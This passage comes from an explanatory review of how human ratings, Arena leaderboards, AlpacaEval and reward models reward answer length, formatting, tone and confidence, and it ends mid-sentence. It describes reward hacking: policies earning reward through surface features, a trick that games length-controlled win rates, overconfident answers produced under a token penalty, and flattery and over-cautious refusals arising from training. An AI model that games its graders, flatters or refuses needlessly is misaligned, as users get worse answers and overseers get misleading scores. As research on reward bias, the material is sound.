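| Coherence (no cut-off, repetition or invented dialogue) | +1.58 | 0.22 |
| Caution markers | +0.05 | 0.16 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 | 0.20 |

Length had the largest weight, although participants had no slider for it. The weight applies to the logarithm of length, so going from 30 to 60 words counts as much as going from 60 to 120. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, longer answers still did better, but the weight on length was only 1.84.

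Length and the other measured features left most of the variation in people's ratings within conversations unexplained. The model's identity and the position on the screen explained 19.5% of that variation, and adding all twelve features raised the figure to 25.6%. Some of the rest is noise, but a scorer built from these features would miss much of what people were responding to.

### Stated priorities and countable criteria

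If people reward what they say they want, someone who cares a lot about safety should give more weight to signs of safety than someone who doesn't. To test this, Chen and colleagues let each person's weight on a feature depend on their stated priorities:

$$\text{weight of person } i \text{ on feature } k = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

$S_{ik}$ is how far person $i$ placed attribute $k$ above or below their own average priority, in standard deviations. A positive $\gamma_k$ means that people who care more about the attribute reward the matching feature more.

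They estimated $\gamma$ using three measures of each attribute. The simplest was the text measure designed to match it. The second was a blend of all twelve features, weighted to predict how strongly participants perceived the attribute in the answer they preferred. The third, a profile, was other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the answer, and didn't use the answer's text. In a joint model, the average $\gamma$ was 0.00 for the text measures, 0.33 for the blends and 0.85 for the profiles.

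| Attribute | Mean stated importance | Text measure | Link between text measure and perceived attribute | $\gamma$, text measure | $\gamma$, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Relevance to the prompt | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | Coherence | 0.09 | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Safety | 80.5 | Caution markers | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
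| Diversity of views | 76.0 | Phrases such as "others argue" | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Personal values | 54.2 | Similarity to self-description | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

People who cared about factuality did not give extra weight to numbers and names, but they did give higher ratings to models that other people found factual. This link was specific to the attribute they cared about, even though models that look strong on one attribute tend to look strong on all of them (the seven profiles have an average correlation of 0.92 across models). When the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average $\gamma$ dropped to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of statistical model. The effect is small, though. Someone who places an attribute one standard deviation above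 their own average gives less than one extra rating point, on a 100-point scale, for each standard deviation of the profile.

A developer who measures "factual" or "safe" by counting features of an answer assumes that the count rises with the attribute, and that people who want the attribute also want more of the features counted. In PRISM neither assumption held for safety. Participants did not see answers with more caution phrases than their rivals as safer, and people who put safety first did not reliably reward those phrases more. Length predicted perceived factuality (0.09) better than the count of numbers and names did. A rubric that gave a point for any cautionary phrase would have rewarded something that people neither perceived as safety nor rated more highly. A developer can check for this problem in advance with little effort by asking people to rate a few hundred answers on the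 attribute itself and testing whether the criterion predicts their ratings among answers to the same prompt.

The finding is stronger evidence against generic criteria than against specific ones. The program counted "risk" or "be careful" anywhere, whether or not the answer needed a warning. A criterion like "Warns that ibuprofen can worsen kidney disease" can also be counted, but somebody has to decide which questions call for it, and PRISM contains no test of such criteria. Perceived safety also differs from actual safety. A pharmacist may rightly insist on a warning that most readers skip, as long as the resulting score is presented as a measure of quality, not satisfaction.

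### People who asked for shorter answers

Participants' comments helped identify who liked long answers, while the sliders were almost no help. Participants could write free-text feedback after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. They found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

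For each conversation, they then calculated a score using only the participant's earlier conversations: the share in which the participant asked for shorter answers minus the share in which they asked for longer ones. An increase in this score from 0 to 1 lowered the weight on length by 3.50 points (standard error 1.05), a large part of the average weight of 5.56. In a similar analysis that used all of a participant's other conversations, the seven relative priorities added no detectable information about the weight on length.

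This is the best evidence in the paper that people can report what they reward, at least when they talk about something as concrete as length. However, requests made in the same conversation as the ratings showed no such association, which is odd if both reflect a stable preference. A check by an independent coder suggests that the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests. The analysis was also exploratory, because the researchers added it after writing their plan.

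The reasons participants gave for preferring an answer closely followed how factual or helpful they had found it (a standardised association of 0.55) and hardly followed its measured features (0.03). Participants gave both their reasons and these ratings on the same form after the conversation, so some of the agreement may just reflect a wish to be consistent. Either way, a developer who reads only the reasons would not discover the weight participants gave to length when choosing.

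People differ in how much they reward length. The weight on length averaged 0.23 on a scale adjusted for each person's spread of ratings, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would rate a shorter answer higher, other things being equal, but half a dozen conversations are too few to identify them. A single model for everyone correctly ordered 65.8% of new pairs of answers. Adding people's stated priorities gave no detectable gain, and adding their comments about length and format raised the figure by 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model for everyone, without any personal information, raised it by 1.11 percentage points.

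### Why longer answers earned more

The weight on length has at least three possible explanations: raters may have mistaken length for substance, the longer answers may have contained more substance, or the text measures may have been so poor that length served as a proxy for quality they missed. A choice between two answers cannot by itself show which is correct. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that a standard preference model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

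The view that longer answers said more is quite plausible for PRISM. The median answer had 57 words, and about 13% of answers stopped mid-sentence because the software capped their length. At that length, a longer answer can easily contain a point that a shorter one lacks. The weight on length was also higher for longer prompts and controversial topics, where there is presumably more to say. Participants found longer answers more "factual and informative". That item combines two qualities, and participants may well have been right about "informative".

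Five of the seven text measures had almost no link with the perception they were supposed to match. This is probably the main reason stated priorities failed to predict the measures' weights, but it may not be the only one. Priorities failed to predict the weights even on coherence and viewpoint phrases, which did follow perceptions to some extent, although the standard errors of about 0.3 leave room for a moderate effect. The profiles also had a statistical advantage, because each one averages many people's impressions.

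PRISM cannot show whether length misled anyone, because nobody checked the answers for truth. The weight of 5.56 is also a poor guide to the much longer answers of 2026. Doubling a 57-word answer may add an explanation, but doubling an 800-word answer may add only repetition. Chen and colleagues wrote a time-stamped plan before they estimated any model of the ratings, but did not register it publicly. The plan included the test of priorities against text measures and treated the profiles as a secondary check. They later added the comparison of all three measures, which produced the figures of 0.00 and 0.85.

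### Assertive wording and missed errors

To show that a surface feature misleads raters, researchers have to vary the feature and check the answers independently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this for assertive wording in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Other versions asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 1,500 texts, marked errors in them, and judged how assertive they were. Because the instructions might change the actual number of errors in a text, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

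Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive texts and fewer in hesitant ones. Crowdworkers marked more errors in hesitant texts than in normal ones, even though the researchers counted fewer, partly because the hesitant texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language did not have this effect. Assertiveness correlated .68 with overall quality ratings, but the researchers point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may sound more assured. The result about missed errors is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied the texts' assertiveness, although the experts whose judgments served as the standard were also testing the hypothesis.

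In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 texts, and other crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. A regression then estimated how much each error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, far more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request, though few people would say that answering matters more than being truthful. Refusal was also the most objective criterion, with the highest agreement among crowdworkers (0.94 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement), while factual error had the lowest (0.64).

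Raters may care more about factual errors than the low weight suggests. The regression relied on crowdworkers' marks, and if those marks miss many errors, the penalty looks smaller than it is. Raters can't penalise errors they don't notice, so a reward model trained on their choices learns little about those errors, much as it would if raters didn't care. Hosking and colleagues offer tentative evidence of the consequence. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than a rival model at the same level of rated quality, though the two models also differed in other ways.

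### What different preference datasets reward

The PRISM analysis and the assertiveness experiments could only find features that somebody had thought to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) describes a three-step method that uses a program to find the features.

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that has to describe each pair with a few features from a short list, here about four out of 32.
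2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, for example "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the two don't match.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length is held constant.

Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The readable features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They may not have caused people's choices, but Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn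 to favour a feature whether or not it is the cause.

The preferences recorded in these datasets conflict. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset the AI company Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users liked informal language, while PRISM's participants disliked it. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets would learn some average of these preferences.

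Counting a feature can be a poor way to score answers even when the feature matters. PRISM's participants marked answers down for declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points), but also for asserting definite opinions (−8). They wanted the model to engage with the topic and stay balanced, so neither more nor less opinion is always better. In Community Alignment, a dataset from 2025, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to the cause is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to penalise answers for stressing sustainability when the user had asked about it.

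Some Community Alignment raters also explained their choices in writing. A language model matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the four discovered features that distinguished the two answers, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random from the rest. Like the requests for shorter answers in PRISM, this suggests that people can partly say what they reward when discussing a particular answer. Format divided these raters more than any other feature. Most preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

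AI judges reward different features than human raters do. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the same method to the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs from PRISM, LMArena and Community Alignment. People and AI judges agreed on roughly 70% of the pairs. GPT-5.1 and Claude penalised answers that complied with harmful requests more than people did, by about six percentage points. On Reddit questions about academic life and the law, GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. On the academic questions, it tended to favour longer and more formal replies, while users preferred short and casual ones.

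Developers can also change what a reward model learns by editing the choices it is trained on. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a request and the other complied. They trained one reward model on the original votes and others on the edited ones, then tested them all on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Accuracy on its safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

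The original model's bias against refusals came from its training votes, and a fairly small number of edits removed much of it. The edits did not make the model reflect the preferences of LMArena's visitors more accurately, since those visitors had chosen the unsafe answers. The researchers overruled them because they wanted the score in these cases to represent quality rather than satisfaction.

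## Separating style from substance in Arena votes

LMArena, now called Arena, supplied some of the votes that Movva and colleagues analysed. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators have measured how much voters reward length and formatting and removed that effect from each model's score. Critics could object that presentation is part of what voters want.

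### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes by logistic regression, estimating one strength $\beta$ for each model, whereas a reward model scores each answer. Two models can be compared even if they have never been paired, because both have results against shared opponents. Arena reports strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes that aren't ties.

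These strengths reflect anything that wins votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, describes how a model that writes correct but terse answers could rank below one that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers.

### Adding style to the regression

Style control adds four terms to the regression, one each for the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists:

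$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Each $z$ is a difference in style, and each $\gamma$ measures how much voters reward it. The strengths $\beta$ now estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched on these four features.

The length difference is $(L_A - L_B)/(L_A + L_B)$, where $L$ counts tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If A writes 500 tokens and B writes 520, the difference is −20/1,020, or about −0.02. If A writes 20 and B writes 40, it is −20/60, or about −0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but the measure is 17 times as large in the second, where B's answer is twice as long as A's. LMSYS then normalised the four differences to make their coefficients comparable.

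The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If model A beats model B more often on the prompts where A writes unusually long answers, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. It then applies the same rate to the usual difference in length between the two models, which lowers the score of a model that always writes long answers.

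LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An increase of one unit in the normalised length difference would raise a model's chance of beating an equally strong one from 50% to 56%, and the same increase for lists would raise it to just under 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Most of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more lists.

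The control changed many ranks in August 2024. Models shared a rank when their scores were too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

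GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small versions of larger models, had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well below it after LMSYS controlled for style. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS had set out to explain why Claude ranked lower than users' experience suggested, so the new order may have looked right to many readers. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the order was right, and the post did not compare the controlled ranking with any independent measure of correctness.

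### Tone and emojis

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the control to emojis and tone. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, and added a term to the regression for each category and one for the number of emojis.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headings | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
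| Bold text | 0.0135 |
| Emojis | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |

Length still had the largest effect, with almost the same coefficient as in 2024. Emojis by themselves did not attract more votes, though the tone categories may have captured some of their effect, since a reply full of emojis is likely to sound enthusiastic.

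Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which the researchers attribute to prompts such as "Roast me". Users who write such prompts are asking for rudeness, so rudeness is part of what makes the answer good. A single coefficient for tone or length averages over prompts that call for that feature and prompts where it is out of place.

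With the new terms in place, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 for anyone to download. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces on his blog, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news report on the launch. But the leaderboard version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one people could download.

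LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

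LMArena then tested the released version. It came 32nd, according to a user's 11 April post that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all older.

Many people accused Meta of cheating, including heise online in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article acknowledges that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but objects that readers were not told the result did not apply to the freely available model. Under the current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that launches a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the two versions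 are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

The fall from 2nd to 32nd shows that tuning a model for votes can move it a long way up the ranking. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from style, because the tuning may also have changed what the answers said. It also doesn't prove reward hacking. Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, so if the score is meant to measure satisfaction, Meta improved what it was meant to measure. If the score is meant to measure quality, the votes alone can't show whether the answers got better.

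### The default ranking since 2025

Around the time of the Llama episode, LMArena's table listed models' ranks without style control before their style-controlled ranks. In a copy of the table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the style-controlled rank is in the second column, and Grok-3 is third there instead of first.

Style control appears to have become the default within a few months. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for 26 August 2025 says that style affects answers based on web searches differently, so the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model during further study. This exception implies that other leaderboards already used style control by default. *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the independent tracking site LLM Reference, labels Arena's text ranking of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view". Arena's public archive of past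 rankings includes versions with and without the control for text, vision, search and documents.

In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections to the regression. Some battles now begin partway through a conversation with a single model, and in these battles voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The mathematics is the same as for style, but the correction for screen position is much easier to defend, because headings and extra length sometimes make an answer better, while being on the left cannot.

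### Is style a confounder or part of the preference?

Supporters of style control want the ranking to measure what a model can do, and see style as a confounder that distorts the comparison. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) makes this case for a competing ranking, based on votes that users cast during ordinary chats. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often wrote long answers, from first place to fourth.

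The opposing view is that a clear layout or a fuller explanation makes an answer more useful to readers. If voters care about presentation, removing its effect discards part of their preference. LMSYS conceded in a 2024 post that people's preferences depend on how a model says things as well as on what it says, and that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

Length is a mediator in Arena votes, one of the ways a model wins or loses them, so calling it a "confounder" somewhat prejudges whether it should count. Prompt difficulty would be a true confounder if one model had received easier prompts than another, because it would affect the votes without being the model's doing. But both models in a battle answer the same prompt, and each produces its own length and formatting. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) also calls length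 a mediator, though an "undesirable" one. Whether it is undesirable depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a chat assistant will read its answers at the length it writes them, and may reasonably want that to count. A company that will set the length and layout in its own software has more use for the controlled ranking. When Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, for instance, OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth. The version tested often returned plain text, which such a company could easily fix.

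Controlling for a mediator can also remove real differences in quality from a ranking. In Scale AI's data, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Its researchers suggest that users may associate a wait with careful work. But some models load slowly because they reason before answering, which may improve the answer. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. Scale AI found that thinking helped on difficult prompts but had little effect on easier ones, so part of that drop may be a penalty for useful reasoning.

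LMSYS similarly warned that, because its analysis is observational, length may share a cause with quality. For example, a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better. Even if voters rewarded only such explanations and didn't care about length, length would still have a positive coefficient in the regression, and controlling for it would lower the scores of every model that explains its reasoning. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, which could avoid this problem.

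The control can also remove too little, because it covers only the features on its list. A model that wins votes by flattering users keeps the benefit unless flattery correlates with length or formatting. The controlled score adjusts the votes for only a few features, so the method doesn't justify calling it "substance". Most readers will do best to look at both rankings, and a large gap between a model's two ranks is a good reason to read some of its answers.

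### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic and much cheaper substitute for Arena. A model answers 805 fixed instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's designers did not at first control for length, because people showed biases similar to the judge's. But once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that Dubois and colleagues think would probably not have worked on people.

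The corrected version estimates what the win rate would be if the model $m$ and the baseline $b$ wrote answers of equal length. It first fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{L_m - L_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the two models' general strength. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. Its value is 0.76 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer and 0.995 when it is three longer. The last term accounts for the difficulty $d_x$ of each instruction. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all instructions.

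The researchers tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose, while its corrected win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. This is good evidence that the correction reduces the advantage of padding, because the researchers deliberately varied length. But a request to be concise may also remove useful content, so the remaining drop below 50% is not necessarily bias.

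The correction created a new way to cheat. Someone could cut a model's answers to a few characters, except where they were already good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised their corrected win rate to 25.9%, while their uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A penalty on large length effects lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

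Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features instead of qualities that are harder to judge, such as factual accuracy. They published before Arena introduced style control, so they were comparing against a ranking that rewarded length.

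Removing the judge's preference for length improved its agreement with voters, who also preferred longer answers, probably because the judge's preference was much stronger than theirs. If voters give length a weight of 1 and the judge gives it a weight of 3, zero is closer to the voters' weight than 3 is. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the judge had overvalued length by the voters' standard, but it doesn't show that the right weight is zero or that either ranking measures correctness. Win rates on AlpacaEval's leaderboard also ranged from about 2% to 50%, and two scorers can easily agree on the broad order of models that far apart.

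## Reward models that favour length, and a penalty that shifted the bias

Arena and AlpacaEval correct for length after the answers have been judged, so their corrections change only a ranking. A preference for long answers does more damage in a reward model, because a policy trained on the model's scores learns to write longer answers.

### How length gets into a learned reward

A reward model can learn to favour length from raters' choices, without anyone programming it to. Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 60% of the recorded pairs, and the reward model can detect only which answer is longer. Its training loss is lowest when its predictions match the 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that happens when the longer answer scores $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points more. If training then penalises departures from the reference policy with a coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, this bonus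 multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by about 58.

A real reward model also responds to content, but the comparisons it learns from don't record whether raters chose an answer for its content or its length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this ambiguity can give weight to a surface feature. Chosen answers may be longer on average, so that length predicts the choice directly. Or length may correlate with content, which itself predicts the choice. Both patterns are properties of the population the pairs are drawn from, so adding more pairs of the same kind would not remove the reliance on length.

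Differences between raters could help in principle. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that if all raters respond to quality but each also has their own quirks, a model can, under certain conditions, recover quality as the part they have in common. The proof doesn't cover a quirk that every rater shares, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from quality. A preference for length is nearly such a quirk, since an estimated nine in ten people in the PRISM ratings gave length a positive weight.

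### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of training on human preferences came from longer answers. They replaced the learned reward with one based on length alone, and training with it reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. Either the longer answers were better, or the judges who measured the improvement also favoured length.

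In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a learned reward. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. Under best-of-N selection, the large model's score gain over the original policy followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ measures the distance from that policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance.

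*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models also favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. A reward model developed a marked format bias even when biased pairs made up less than 1% of its training data.

RM-Bench, a benchmark by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), controls for style by presenting right and wrong answers in several styles. In its hardest pairs, the wrong answer has the more favourable length or formatting. Leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy on these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

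By 2026 some reward models had the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of which scored near the top of a current benchmark. For each school mathematics question in a set, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so an unbiased reward model should prefer it to the wrong one equally often with or without padding.

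The oldest of the five, built on DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at ordinary lengths, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, often scoring the short wrong answer higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length and had apparently overcorrected. If the score is meant to measure quality, ranking a correct 477-word answer to a school arithmetic problem below a wrong answer is a clear error, even though few people would want an answer that long.

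All five models also penalised hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers, every model scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, and hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, human raters missed more errors in assertive texts, so the human choices used to train reward models may well contain the same bias.

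### Training with a penalty on tokens

An obvious remedy for length bias is to charge the policy for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when developers do this. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt. The reward for an answer $y$ of $n(y)$ tokens to a prompt $x$ was

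$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the price of 100 tokens. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, so one of the three settings was a control without any penalty. They trained four policies at each setting from different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

They then tested every policy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, where it had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

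| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

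Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. The last row is the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice results held up. But the policies also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty must have caused both. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which a correction stops one surface feature from raising the reward and the policy earns reward through another. They suggest that hedging was the link. Reward models give hedged answers lower scores, and hedges also use up tokens, so the penalty further rewarded dropping them.

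The gap between average confidence and average accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policies' answers when they were more confident, and they did not count refusals. The penalty may have mainly harmed the recall of facts, with the rise in confidence as a minor side effect. The steady multiple-choice results are evidence against general damage, although picking a letter is easier than producing a name.

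The experiment also had little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token cap limited how much they could grow. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a length penalty can do harm than evidence about what happens when developers correct a severe bias.

The four policies at the highest penalty seem to have differed a good deal, since the 95% interval for their accuracy on open questions runs from 29% to 52%. At $\lambda = 4$, most of the changes are too small to separate from chance. The experiment also used only one small policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Its results don't show whether a larger model would lose less accuracy, perhaps because it has learned more facts, or whether a longer training run would lead to worse ways of earning the reward.

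Two other findings that Lamparth and colleagues cite make substitution more plausible as a general problem, because they show other ways for a policy to earn reward when writing more no longer works. Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three other models with a different reward model. The policies' win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. Wang and colleagues audited the Skywork reward model by testing 17 candidate features while holding length fixed. The reward model rewarded ten of them that a strong AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

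Pressure to be brief might also make a policy flatter users by agreeing with them more. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, perhaps because disagreement needs more explanation. In the training experiment, though, the policies showed no significant change in how often they gave up a correct answer when the user objected.

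### Why tests on existing answers can miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking that its scores no longer track length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee a good result after training, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses a toy world in which each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a level of accuracy, all measured in standard deviations. Only accuracy counts as quality, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus accuracy. The correction appears to work well in the test collection, where the three features are unrelated. The score no longer depends on length, and its correlation with quality rises from $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx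 0.71$.

In the answers that the reference policy writes, the features may be related. Training then raises whatever the reward pays for, along with anything that tends to accompany it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between length and accuracy in those answers, the correction changes the trained policy's average accuracy by

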